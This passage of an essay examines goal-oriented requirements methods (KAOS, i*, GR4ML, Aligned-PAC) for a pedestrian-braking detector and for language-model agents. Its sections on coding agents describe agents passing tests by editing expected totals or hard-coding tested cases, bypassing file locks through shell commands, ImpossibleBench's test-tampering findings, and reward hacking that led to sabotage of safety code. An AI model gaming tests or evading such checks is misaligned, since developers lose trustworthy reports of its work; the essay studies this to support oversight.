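| Larger model | Medium instead of small YOLOv5 | Accuracy score up from 0.47 to 0.55; time per frame up from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds; late braking at short distance |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians | Collisions in previously failing scenarios down from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in 50% fog up from 0% to 100% |
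| Few examples | Further training with 50 labelled failures | Confidence up by less than 5%; child and fog failures remained |
| Cautious braking | Partial braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Child collisions down from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs); no more failures to stop for adults when brightness varied |
| Revised requirement | Stated limits for visibility, latency and confidence, with graded promises about braking | No separate measurement |

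A better average score doesn't settle whether a car is safer, as the larger model shows. Mean average precision measures how well the detector finds and locates objects across a whole test set, but braking for a nearby pedestrian also depends on time. Bennaceur and colleagues blame the late braking on the larger model's longer processing time, but the difference is 1.6 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about two centimetres. Something else probably contributed, such as the number of frames the larger model needed before its confidence score was high enough. In a related version, they changed the model and its thresholds together, and the car missed fewer children but braked needlessly more often.

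Fine-tuning has the best figures, but the test favoured it. The 1,000 examples came from CARLA-BSP, a dataset of simulated pedestrians made with the same simulator that ran the tests, so the assumption that the training data match the world was nearly true by construction. Outside the simulator, the engineer would have to establish that match, which is the hard part of D for a learned component. Bennaceur and colleagues also don't state how many runs produced the 0% and 100%. If the fog test again used five runs per pedestrian type, five successes out of five would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

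The test with 50 examples used 45 for training and kept five for checking. It suggests that a team can't repair a detector by training it on a handful of its mistakes. It doesn't show how many would be enough, because the sets differed in the source of their examples as well as in size.

Cautious braking worked with the detector unchanged, so it is the repair closest to treating the detector's goal as an expectation. There were 2 collisions in 25 runs, so if the runs were independent, the true collision rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%. Bennaceur and colleagues report no figure for needless stops after this repair. A car that starts braking at 30% confidence would presumably make more needless stops, which SMIRK's developers rate as potentially fatal.

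The revised requirement has no result of its own because it changes the standard used to measure the others. It is the weakening strategy from obstacle analysis and has the same drawback, since somebody else must protect the pedestrians whom the new wording leaves out. Fine-tuning does not clearly fit any of van Lamsweerde and Letier's strategies. It changes how the agent behaves but keeps the same goal and responsible agent. In written code, this would be ordinary debugging, which requirements engineers could leave to programmers, but with a trained detector, the engineers' list of obstacles determines which examples the team collects.

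Bennaceur and colleagues conclude that repairs across several levels cut child collisions from 100% to 8%. The 8% figure appears to come from cautious braking alone, and they give no result for all the repairs together. They also say that their results don't separate the effect of REAL from that of the repair techniques, and that they didn't design the study to show that REAL beats another process. An experienced team might have fine-tuned the detector on children without drawing a goal graph. The example had one learned component and varied a few conditions. Testing for a dog running into the road would require a larger grammar, because a search can't find failures that the grammar leaves out.

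The repairs are also not guaranteed to end, because a change at one level can cause a failure at another. The conditions under which they do end are an open question.

### Goals for the model's purpose and its data

REAL starts after someone has decided to build a detector. GR4ML, a modelling framework by Soroosh Nalchigar and the i* researcher Eric Yu, covers the earlier decision about what a model should predict and why. GR4ML has three linked views, according to the University of Toronto's description.

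Suppose the carmaker wants fewer collisions caused by dirty lenses. In the Business View, a service manager must decide which cars to call in for cleaning, and needs to know which lenses will be dirty next month. In the Analytics Design View, that question becomes a prediction goal, and the modeller compares algorithms by softgoals such as speed or ease of explanation. The Data Preparation View shows which tables the prediction requires and how to clean and combine them. An engineer who wonders why the company keeps a table of car-wash visits could trace it back to the manager's decision.

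Nalchigar and Yu, in *Using Conceptual Modeling to Drive Machine Learning Solutions Development*, summarise a health care case study of their GR4ML framework. The modellers arrived at a description of an existing analytics product without knowing what it looked like. The study also found requirements that the project would otherwise have missed, and participants liked starting from business goals. However, GR4ML lacked guidance on how far a goal model should extend and did not support ranking requirements. The study covered only one project and was assessed by people who had designed the framework. It supports GR4ML as a way to decide which model to build, which is a separate question from whether the trained model meets its goal.

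Yamani, AlAmoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems*, apply goal models to the data themselves. They collected 14 concerns from the literature, including accuracy, balance, freshness, legality and privacy, and arranged them as softgoals with supporting tasks. The user adjusts the importance of each softgoal to suit the problem and scores a dataset from 0 to 100. Yamani and colleagues propose rejecting datasets that score below 70.

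The goal model was applied to two past projects, one of which aimed to diagnose anaemia from videos of fingertips. Its researchers had planned for 100 participants but recruited 80, with too few men, people with fair skin and people with moderate or severe anaemia. After they removed some of the healthy participants, 60 people remained, split 3, 5, 12 and 40 across the four classes. A rule of thumb in the goal model requires at least ten cases per class, but it checks only the total, so 60 people pass the threshold of 40 even though one class has three members. A separate measure of balance exposed the problem, with a score of 20 out of 100. The project eventually stopped because the system missed too many cases and performed badly for people with fair skin.

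The other project forecast solar radiation, and the number of years alone did not determine whether it had enough data. Two years were enough for one city but not for Najran in Saudi Arabia, where several months were missing and rainfall had been unusual.

Yamani and colleagues report that their scores agreed with the outcomes in both cases, but they knew the outcomes when they chose the scores. A fair test would score datasets before anyone trains a model on them. Some of their thresholds come from practitioners' rules of thumb, and they don't claim that the model suits deep learning. Their diagram also has a single actor, Data, which can't be held responsible for anything. The diagram would therefore again omit the company whose staff never label wheelchair users as pedestrians. An i* modeller would add this supplier as an actor and make the carmaker's softgoals depend on it.

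### What developers find hard

Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 people at five companies. The interviewees found it hard to specify requirements in advance, and often relied on scenarios and on an operational design domain, a statement of the conditions in which the system should work. They also struggled to break down and trace requirements, to specify unusual cases, and to write specifications for data and labels.

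Breaking requirements down is the central activity in KAOS, so this is a reason not to assume that refinement will be easy for perception. In the example car, somebody still has to decide whether a frame with a blurred shape in it "shows a pedestrian", even with a clear distinction on paper between what the frames show and what the detector reports.

The requirements also keep changing. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) describes perception work as cycles of collecting data, labelling, retraining and validating, with requirements evolving throughout. Requirements debt refers to the problems that build up when a team leaves requirements incomplete, inconsistent or out of date. A goal graph that a team doesn't revise after repeated retraining is a clear example.

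Romao and colleagues tried to manage this change at EXA, a Brazilian cybersecurity company, with an approach called RefineML. The team uses a checklist of 60 concerns about goals, users, infrastructure, models and data, and releases the model in successive versions, each with its own measures and acceptance criteria. In questionnaires and interviews, participants said the approach was useful, particularly for communication and for discovering early whether an idea was feasible. They still had trouble estimating effort and turning concerns about machine learning into requirements a team could work on. The evaluation recorded opinions, so it doesn't show whether the models improved.

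### From a guarantee to a rate

Refinement still works for the braking car because the KAOS argument never depended on how the detector operates. The detector is still the one agent responsible for image ⇒ ◊≤d2 report, although the carmaker now also needs a named team responsible for the training pictures. Engineers can still attach obstacles to that goal, even if they find them by searching. Entailment, however, is weaker. With a trained detector, engineers can claim only that the car brakes at some rate under the conditions they have tested, not that it brakes in every case that satisfies D.

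The engineer needs a separate rate for each environment condition. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) replaces the camera and network with a table of probabilities for each condition, and combines these tables with ordinary models of the controller and vehicle. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. A program can use it to calculate how often the whole system fails.

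An invented example shows why the conditions have to stay separate. Suppose the detector has three chances to report a pedestrian before it is too late to brake. At each chance it succeeds with probability 0.9 in clear weather and 0.5 in fog. It misses all three in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of clear crossings and in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of foggy ones. If 10% of crossings are foggy, the car misses 0.09% + 1.25% = 1.34% of pedestrians. An engineer who first averaged the two conditions would get a success rate of 0.86 per chance and a miss rate of 0.14 × 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.27%. This is about a fifth of the correct figure, because the average ignores the fact that fog at a crossing affects all three chances.

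The same mistake can occur within a single condition. A detector that has never learned to recognise wheelchair users may miss one at all three chances, even in perfect weather. The calculation is right only if the engineer has made "wheelchair user" a separate condition, and she can't do that for conditions nobody has thought of.

Each added condition also increases the number of tests. Two sizes of pedestrian, two distances, two directions and three kinds of weather make 24 combinations. If each combination needs 3,000 faultless crossings to check a limit of one miss in a thousand, she has to run 72,000 crossings and repeat them after every retraining. A simulator makes that practical, but D must then include the assumption that the simulator resembles the road.

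Finally, because the rate holds only under stated conditions, the engineer has to refine the top-level goal further. She needs one subgoal for crossings inside the tested range, another for what the car does outside it, and a third for detecting when the car leaves the range. The third is as easy to overlook as the waiting train in van Lamsweerde's railway example, and Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees named it among their difficulties. In KAOS terms it is a problem of monitorability, because the example car has only a camera to detect fog, and fog impairs the camera. The engineer has to assign the subgoal to another sensor, a weather service or the driver, and then ask what could stop that agent from meeting it.

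## Language-model agents: goals assigned and goals inferred

The braking car's detector can only report a pedestrian or not report one, so an engineer can count its errors of each kind. A language-model agent has many more options. It is a program that repeatedly gives a large language model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then carries out the step the model's output describes, such as running a command or editing a file. Nobody wrote the rule that picks the steps or can list all the possible steps beforehand.

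People instruct language-model agents in ordinary sentences such as "make the tests pass", which are easy to copy into an i* or KAOS model as assigned goals. A reader of the model may then treat the same sentence as an inferred goal and expect the agent to act on it in untested situations.

### Roles that a machine plays imperfectly

In 2024 Eric Yu proposed extending i* to AI systems. He uses one concept of actor for people, machines and combinations of the two, so that engineers can decide what each actor should do before they choose which parts to automate. His example is a health app that reminds its user to exercise. Either the app or a friend could play the role of reminding the user, and he suggests testing which does it better.

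i* already separated roles from the agents that play them. Yu now adds that an AI agent may not fully meet the expectations in its role, because it works on probabilistic principles. He compares this with people, whose roles often describe what they aspire to. A modeller can draw the role and the agent as two actors inside a larger one, and any mismatch between them then appears as a dependency that the agent fails to satisfy.

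He also proposes two new links. DEVELOPS-THRU connects an actor to whoever gives it abilities by explicit programming or instruction, and LEARNS-THRU connects it to whatever gives it abilities through examples. The app's reminders have a LEARNS-THRU link to a process that uses the user's activity patterns, and a DEVELOPS-THRU link to a team that adds advice from health experts. The actors at both ends of a link have their own interests. In the braking car, a LEARNS-THRU link from the detector to its training would lead a modeller to the company that labels the training pictures.

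Yu wants models to include values and emotions as well as goals, because people sometimes act on values against their own interests and because AI that learns from people picks up their biases. He has not decided whether to represent a value as a kind of goal or as a belief that counts for or against an option.

Yu calls the proposal a first step in a vision. He leaves the notation, reasoning rules and tools to later work, and uses the health app only as an illustration, so there is no evidence yet that the extra concepts help. One of his arguments is also weaker for language models than for older software. He says modellers may attribute intentions to machines because machines embody their designers' intents and reasons. That is true of the brake controller, whose threshold somebody chose for a reason. A language model's developers had intents too, but an engineer still needs to find out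 whether the model's behaviour embodies them.

### Limits written in a prompt and limits written in code

Two projects from 2026 apply goal models directly to language-model agents. *4D-ARE*, by Bo Yu (not Eric Yu) and Zhao (2026), starts from an agent at a bank. When a manager asked why a region had reached only 80% of its target, the agent gave correct figures but no explanation. Yu and Zhao blame themselves for never specifying what the agent should reason about.

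Their method begins with interviews. Experts list the questions that managers ask and say which factors explain which, sorted into results, processes, supporting resources and long-term conditions. The engineers then turn the answers into a system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent receives before any request. They map concepts from goal modelling onto parts of this prompt:

| Goal modelling | 4D-ARE |
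|---|---|
| Goal hierarchy | Chain of causes to check, from results back to long-term conditions |
| Softgoal | Rule for interpreting a figure |
| Obstacle | Something the agent must not do, such as recommend a dismissal |

Yu and Zhao compared the prompt with a general one on 20 queries that they wrote themselves, and a single rater counted features of the answers. The average number of prohibited statements per answer fell from 2.1 to 0.1. Answers covered 3.8 of the four groups on average, up from 1.2, as expected given that the prompt tells the agent to work through all four. Yu and Zhao caution that these results are preliminary. The agent also takes its causes from the experts' chain, so an answer would sound just as convincing if the experts were wrong.

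Two members of the team separately built the chain for one question. Their chains had the same main path and shared 80% of the secondary factors. This is limited evidence of repeatability, a quality on which Estrada's analysts rated i* poorly.

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yijun Yu, 2026) uses i* itself. Its model has five actors: the user, the agent system, the language-model provider, the tool providers, and an operator who relies on the agent system for security, monitoring and cost control. Inside the agent system, the modeller looks for tasks that serve an ordinary goal and also affect softgoals. For example, "Call the language model" affects security, cost, reliability and the operator's ability to see what is happening.

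Code that protects a softgoal has to run with every task that affects the softgoal, so programmers tend to copy the code. Yijun Yu therefore describes 12 patterns that each put this code in one place and run it automatically before, after or around a function. Four are specific to agents. They restrict the files, commands and websites that a tool may touch, scan text for attempts to manipulate the agent, limit spending on the language model, and record each action with its reason.

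A case study of ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework, found code for limiting the rate of actions in 29 of its 200 files, in three independent versions. A reconstruction with eight functions reduced about 195 lines of this code to eight, not counting the shared library that those eight lines call. The measurements are rough because a search for words such as "auth" or "secret" determined which files counted as security-related. Yijun Yu also accepts that other analysts might find different patterns.

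The two projects differ in what happens when the language model produces a forbidden step. A sentence in 4D-ARE's prompt makes the step less likely, while a check in ordinary code blocks it whatever the model outputs, provided that every route to the forbidden action passes through the check.

### Whether goal methods assume a consistent agent

Yu and Zhao justify their new method partly by claiming that goal-oriented requirements engineering assumes agents behave consistently, whereas language-model agents are probabilistic. Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) similarly claim in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* that KAOS and Tropos assume rational agents whose reasoning an engineer has written by hand.

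The description suits the last phase of Tropos, in which programmers write the plans. It suits KAOS less well, because an assigned goal in KAOS is only a demand on the agent. KAOS engineers have assigned goals to drivers and ambulance crews, searched for obstacles that make those goals fail, and used the probabilities of those obstacles in their calculations.

The claim is wrong for i*. Eric Yu started from the premise that nobody can fully know or control the actors in a model, and an i* dependency exists only where the dependee might fail to deliver.

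Yu and Zhao also object that goal methods treat obstacles as exceptions, while a language-model agent needs prohibitions among its main instructions. But KAOS has had prohibitions from the start, as Avoid goals. Their remaining objection is fair, since goal methods lead to specifications for code, and nothing in KAOS or i* helps an engineer word a goal so that a language model acts on it. i* also has no place for numbers, so a modeller can show that the agent may fail the user but not how often.

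### A coding agent told to make the tests pass

An invented example shows how far the dependency types help. An online shop offers 10% off orders of £100 or more, but its program applies the discount only to orders above £100. The program has a file of tests, each listing an order and its correct total. Two tests fail because they use orders of exactly £100, for which the program returns £100 instead of £90. A developer asks a coding agent to make the tests pass.

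This is a goal dependency, so the dependee, here the agent, chooses how to achieve the goal. The agent could correct the comparison in the discount rule. It could also change the expected totals in the test file from £90 to £100, or add a line that returns £90 for exactly the orders in the tests. All three would deliver what the developer asked for.

An engineer using KAOS could find the gap by asking why the developer wants the tests to pass. The developer wants customers to pay the right totals, and passing tests are evidence of that only while the tests contain the right totals. This condition is not a domain property, because a domain property holds whatever the machine does, and this machine can edit the test file. The engineer needs a further subgoal, that the expected totals stay as the team wrote them, and somebody has to be responsible for it.

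The developer could switch to a task dependency and tell the agent to change "more than" to "at least" in the discount rule. This would rule out the other routes, but she would first have to find the fault herself, which is most of the work. A looser instruction, such as "fix the program and leave the tests alone", would still allow the special line for the tested orders.

Or she could add a softgoal dependency for a change that the team is happy to maintain. In Yu's original i*, the depender has the final say on a softgoal, so the agent has to show her its change and she accepts or rejects it. Under iStar 2.0, the agent would make that judgement.

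She can also lock the test file or run tests the agent has never seen, instead of relying on instructions. The table shows which routes each measure would catch.

| What the agent does | Original request | Test file locked | New tests | Developer reads the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the comparison | met | allowed | pass | accepts |
| Changes the expected totals | met | blocked | fail | rejects |
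| Returns £90 for the tested orders only | met | allowed | fail | rejects |
| Corrects the comparison but breaks orders in euros | met | allowed | fail if one uses euros | may not notice |

The lock works only if it covers every way of changing the file. An agent that can't change the tests with its file editor may still change them with a shell command. Yijun Yu found that ZeroClaw checked file paths in three different ways, so fixing one check might not fix the others.

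A language-model agent's tendency to pick one route over another comes from its training and its prompt, so adding or deleting a softgoal in the diagram doesn't change it. The modeller also can't draw every route as an OR-branch, because the agent composes its plan while it works. In a BDI program, by contrast, an engineer can read all the plans for a goal.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. An agent can then pass only by breaking the instructions or tampering with the tests. Leading models often passed, and their pass rates depended on the wording of the prompt and their access to the tests.

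A modeller can explain such an agent's behaviour without treating it as an attacker with anti-goals, the way KAOS engineers treat thieves. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) points out that a program can pass every supplied test and still fail on an untested input, and that optimising an incomplete criterion is enough to produce such failures without deliberate deception.

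### Two goals that fit the same training

Suppose the coding agent's developers trained it by rewarding passed tests, on tasks where every test was correct and the test files were locked. In all of these tasks, an agent pursuing "the tests pass" and an agent pursuing "the program does what people want" would take the same steps. The training record can't tell the two apart, and Bayes' rule shows why more of the same data doesn't help:

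odds after training = odds before training × P(behaviour | first goal) / P(behaviour | second goal)

Both goals predict the behaviour equally well, so the fraction on the right is 1. An observer remains as unsure of the agent's goal as at the start, however many tasks it completes. The two goals predict different behaviour only when the agent meets a wrong test or an unlocked file.

In goal misgeneralisation, a trained system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal that nobody intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) reports an example from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still jumped skilfully over the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the right-hand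 end.

The intended goal and the reward were both correct in that experiment, whereas the shop's request was flawed. *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals* (Shah et al., 2022) gives a similar example with a language model. The model's prompt contained sample conversations in which it asked for the values of two unknowns in a sum and then gave the answer. Given a sum with no unknowns, the model still asked a question, such as what the value of 6 was. The samples fitted "ask for what is missing" and "ask before answering" equally well.

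A 2025 Anthropic experiment suggests that the same cheating can lead to different behaviour later. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained models on coding tasks that had exploitable tests. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated ways, for example by sabotaging code for safety research. When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. An observer who saw only the coding tasks would have seen similar behaviour from both groups.

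An assigned goal in a goal model is a limited forecast of what an agent will do. Even if the engineer assigned the right goal and every training run satisfied it, the agent's runs in new conditions may not.

### Scoring an inferred goal

The goal assigned to an agent may not predict its behaviour, so an engineer can ask which goal does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to score candidate goals. It formalises Dennett's rule that ascribing a goal is justified only if the goal helps predict behaviour. The method works out how an agent pursuing a candidate goal would act, then measures how much better this predicts the real agent's choices than random guessing does.

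For a single decision among n options, the calculation is short. Let U(a) be the value of option a under the candidate goal, and let π(a) be how often the agent takes it. An agent pursuing the goal with determination β would take option a with probability

p(a) = e^(βU(a)) / Σ e^(βU(b)), summing over all options b

The score is the largest value, over all choices of β, of

Σ π(a) · log₂(n · p(a))

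A score of zero means that the goal predicts no better than guessing. MacDermott and colleagues' full method handles sequences of decisions.

This example uses the shop's agent and invented frequencies. The agent has three options: a correct fix, a faulty fix, and editing the tests. An option has the value 1 if it achieves the goal and 0 if it doesn't.

| Condition | Correct fix | Faulty fix | Edits the tests | Score for "tests pass" | Score for "program is right" |
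|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test file locked | 90% | 5% | 5%, without success | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Test file open | 35% | 5% | 60% | 0.35 | 0.00 |

When the file is locked, only the correct fix achieves either goal, so the scores are equal, as expected from Bayes' rule. When the file is open, the goal "tests pass" still predicts that the agent will avoid the faulty fix. The goal "program is right" predicts almost nothing, because the agent chooses the correct fix only slightly more than a third of the time.

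The engineer learned this only because she opened the file. A score describes the agent only under the conditions in which it was observed, so before she can measure anything, she has to list the candidate goals and guess which conditions would distinguish them. MacDermott and colleagues have a version of the measure for unknown goals, but the engineer still chooses the variables that a goal may be about.

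A later measure starts from the goal that people give the agent. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) describes tests of how well models did the separate parts of a block-stacking task, such as estimating heights. From these results, the researchers calculated how well each model should do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, then compared this forecast with its actual performance. Most models fell short of the forecast, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. The measure tests effort towards an assigned goal, so it wouldn't reveal that an agent was working hard towards a different goal that requires the same steps.

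### Requirements that the agent has not met

Practitioners mostly find out what their agents do by watching them. Cannavale and colleagues interviewed 36 people who build language-model agents and describe a cycle in which the team scopes the need, builds the agent, observes its behaviour, and revises what it asks for. As the cycle repeats, the requirement changes from a fixed specification into criteria for judging behaviour. The participants came largely from the researchers' contacts and a public call, and six of them later confirmed that the account matched their experience. The study describes what these teams say they do and doesn't show that the cycle yields good agents.

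If a team revises the agent until it passes the evaluation, and revises the evaluation when the agent can't pass it, the final score shows mainly that the two fit each other. The same problem arises when a developer's agent can edit the tests.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a remedy that they call Aligned-PAC learning. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is a theory of when success on sampled examples extends to new examples. They extend it from examples to requirements. Each requirement is a triple (ℓ, D, τ): a loss ℓ that measures how badly the agent does, a distribution D of situations, and a threshold τ for the acceptable average loss. Assume that some larger population T of requirements represents what people want. The aim is then to find an agent h with the smallest probability of violating a requirement drawn from it:

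P over (ℓ, D, τ) from T of [ average of ℓ(h, x) over x from D > τ ]

Their example is a car trained to imitate human drivers. Suppose model A imitates slightly better than model B on wide, empty roads but is worse at rare hazards. A may score better on average because wide, empty roads are so common. If hazards have a separate threshold, A fails it, however well it drives on those roads.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure the gap between training and the wider population of requirements by averaging the squared amounts by which an agent's losses exceed their thresholds, then subtracting the training average from the population average. Suppose the coding agent meets every requirement it trained on but fails one in ten unseen requirements, such as leaving test files unchanged, with a loss of 0.6 against a threshold of 0.1. The population average is 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, and the training average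 is zero, so the gap is also 0.025. An agent that failed the training requirements just as badly would have a gap of zero, so a zero gap alone doesn't show that an agent meets its requirements.

They also work out how much testing a simple pass-or-fail check needs. The tester chooses three numbers: the margin γ by which a violation must exceed its threshold to count, the share ε of requirements the agent may violate by that margin, and the risk δ of accepting an agent that violates more. She then needs

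- ⌈2 ln(1/δ) / ε⌉ requirements, drawn at random, and
- ⌈ln 2 / (2γ²)⌉ fresh examples for each of them.

When all three numbers are 0.05, the test uses 120 requirements with 139 examples each, or 16,680 examples in total. An agent that violates more than 5% of the requirements by more than 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of passing all 120.

The guarantee holds only if the team fixed the agent before the test. A team that uses the result to improve its agent needs new requirements for the next test, which conflicts with the practitioners' cycle of revising. The guarantee also covers only requirements in T. If nobody thinks of "leave the tests alone" or a similar requirement, the agent can pass all 120 and still edit the tests. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent might generate requirements, but warn that it might share blind spots with the agent under test.

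Their second result is that, under strong assumptions, repeatedly training models while giving more weight to the requirements they fail produces a collection of models that together satisfy every training requirement on average. They leave open how many requirements an agent has to train on before it also succeeds on the rest, which is the question that goal misgeneralisation raises.

Aligned-PAC replaces the KAOS proof that subgoals guarantee their parent goal. It treats the subgoals as a sample, so an agent's success on them is evidence of how it will do on other subgoals of the same kind. This is more realistic when nobody can prove anything about the agent. But it loses refinement's ability to expose a missing subgoal through a failed proof, because a sample gives no sign of what its population leaves out.

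### As an actor, as a component, or as both

One argument for modelling language-model agents as actors is that few other methods work at the start of a project. Before anyone has run a coding agent, the developer can already see that she has not specified how it should reach its goal, that the operator depends on her to review changes, and that both of them depend on a model provider who may replace the model next month. Yu compares bringing a black-box AI agent into one's work to a company buying another company, since either may come with obligations to third parties. An actor model supports this kind of reasoning without any claim about what happens inside the agent. But as with any i* model, the modeller can revise it to fit unexpected behaviour after the fact. If the agent edits the tests, for example, the modeller can add "finish quickly" to its softgoals.

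Others would drop the goals and treat the agent as a component that may do harmful things, so that nobody has to decide what it wants. One way to do this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent, diagram who controls what, and ask whether each control action could be dangerous if the controller gives it, omits it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too early or late. For the coding agent, changing a test file is dangerous when the test was right, and failing to stop and report is dangerous when the instructions and the tests conflict. STPA doesn't assign failure rates, since accidents can happen while every part works as specified, but engineers can measure a rate for each dangerous action it identifies.

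The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists a similar requirements method, in which engineers trace people's values through possible losses and unsafe behaviour to safety requirements. It also finds that requirements methods for agents, and the evidence for them, are still limited in covering people's needs, reconciling conflicts and keeping up with system changes.

A rate has the same weakness for a coding agent as for a pedestrian detector. If the agent leaves the tests alone in all 300 trial runs, and the runs are independent, the developer can be 95% confident that it tampers with the tests in fewer than 1% of such tasks. But if every trial task had an honest solution, while 5% of her real tasks have none and the agent tampers in 40% of those, it tampers in at least 2% of her real tasks, twice the limit she thought she had established. A long list of dangerous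 actions has a similar gap when the agent can write and run its own programs, because many harmful actions then appear as an ordinary command to run a program.

It makes sense to use both kinds of model if each answers the questions it suits. The actor model helps the developer decide whom a failure would hurt and which instructions leave too much open. Hazard analysis lists actions to block or measure, and tests measure how often they occur. Even combined, these methods are no substitute for a well-behaved agent. In *Regret Dominates Surprise*, Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) added a risk check based on KAOS obstacles to recorded runs of seven models on harmful tasks. The check raised refusals only for the two models that already refused more than 80% of the time.

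A developer can use an inferred goal to decide where to test next, which neither a dependency diagram nor a failure rate shows her. If "tests pass" predicts the coding agent's choices better than "program is right", she should suspect that the agent treats other signals of success the same way. For example, if asked to stop a full-disk alarm, it might raise the alarm's limit and leave the disk full. She can set up that situation on a spare machine, write down her prediction, and count how often it comes true. If the agent clears the disk every time, she should drop the inferred goal or narrow it to test files.
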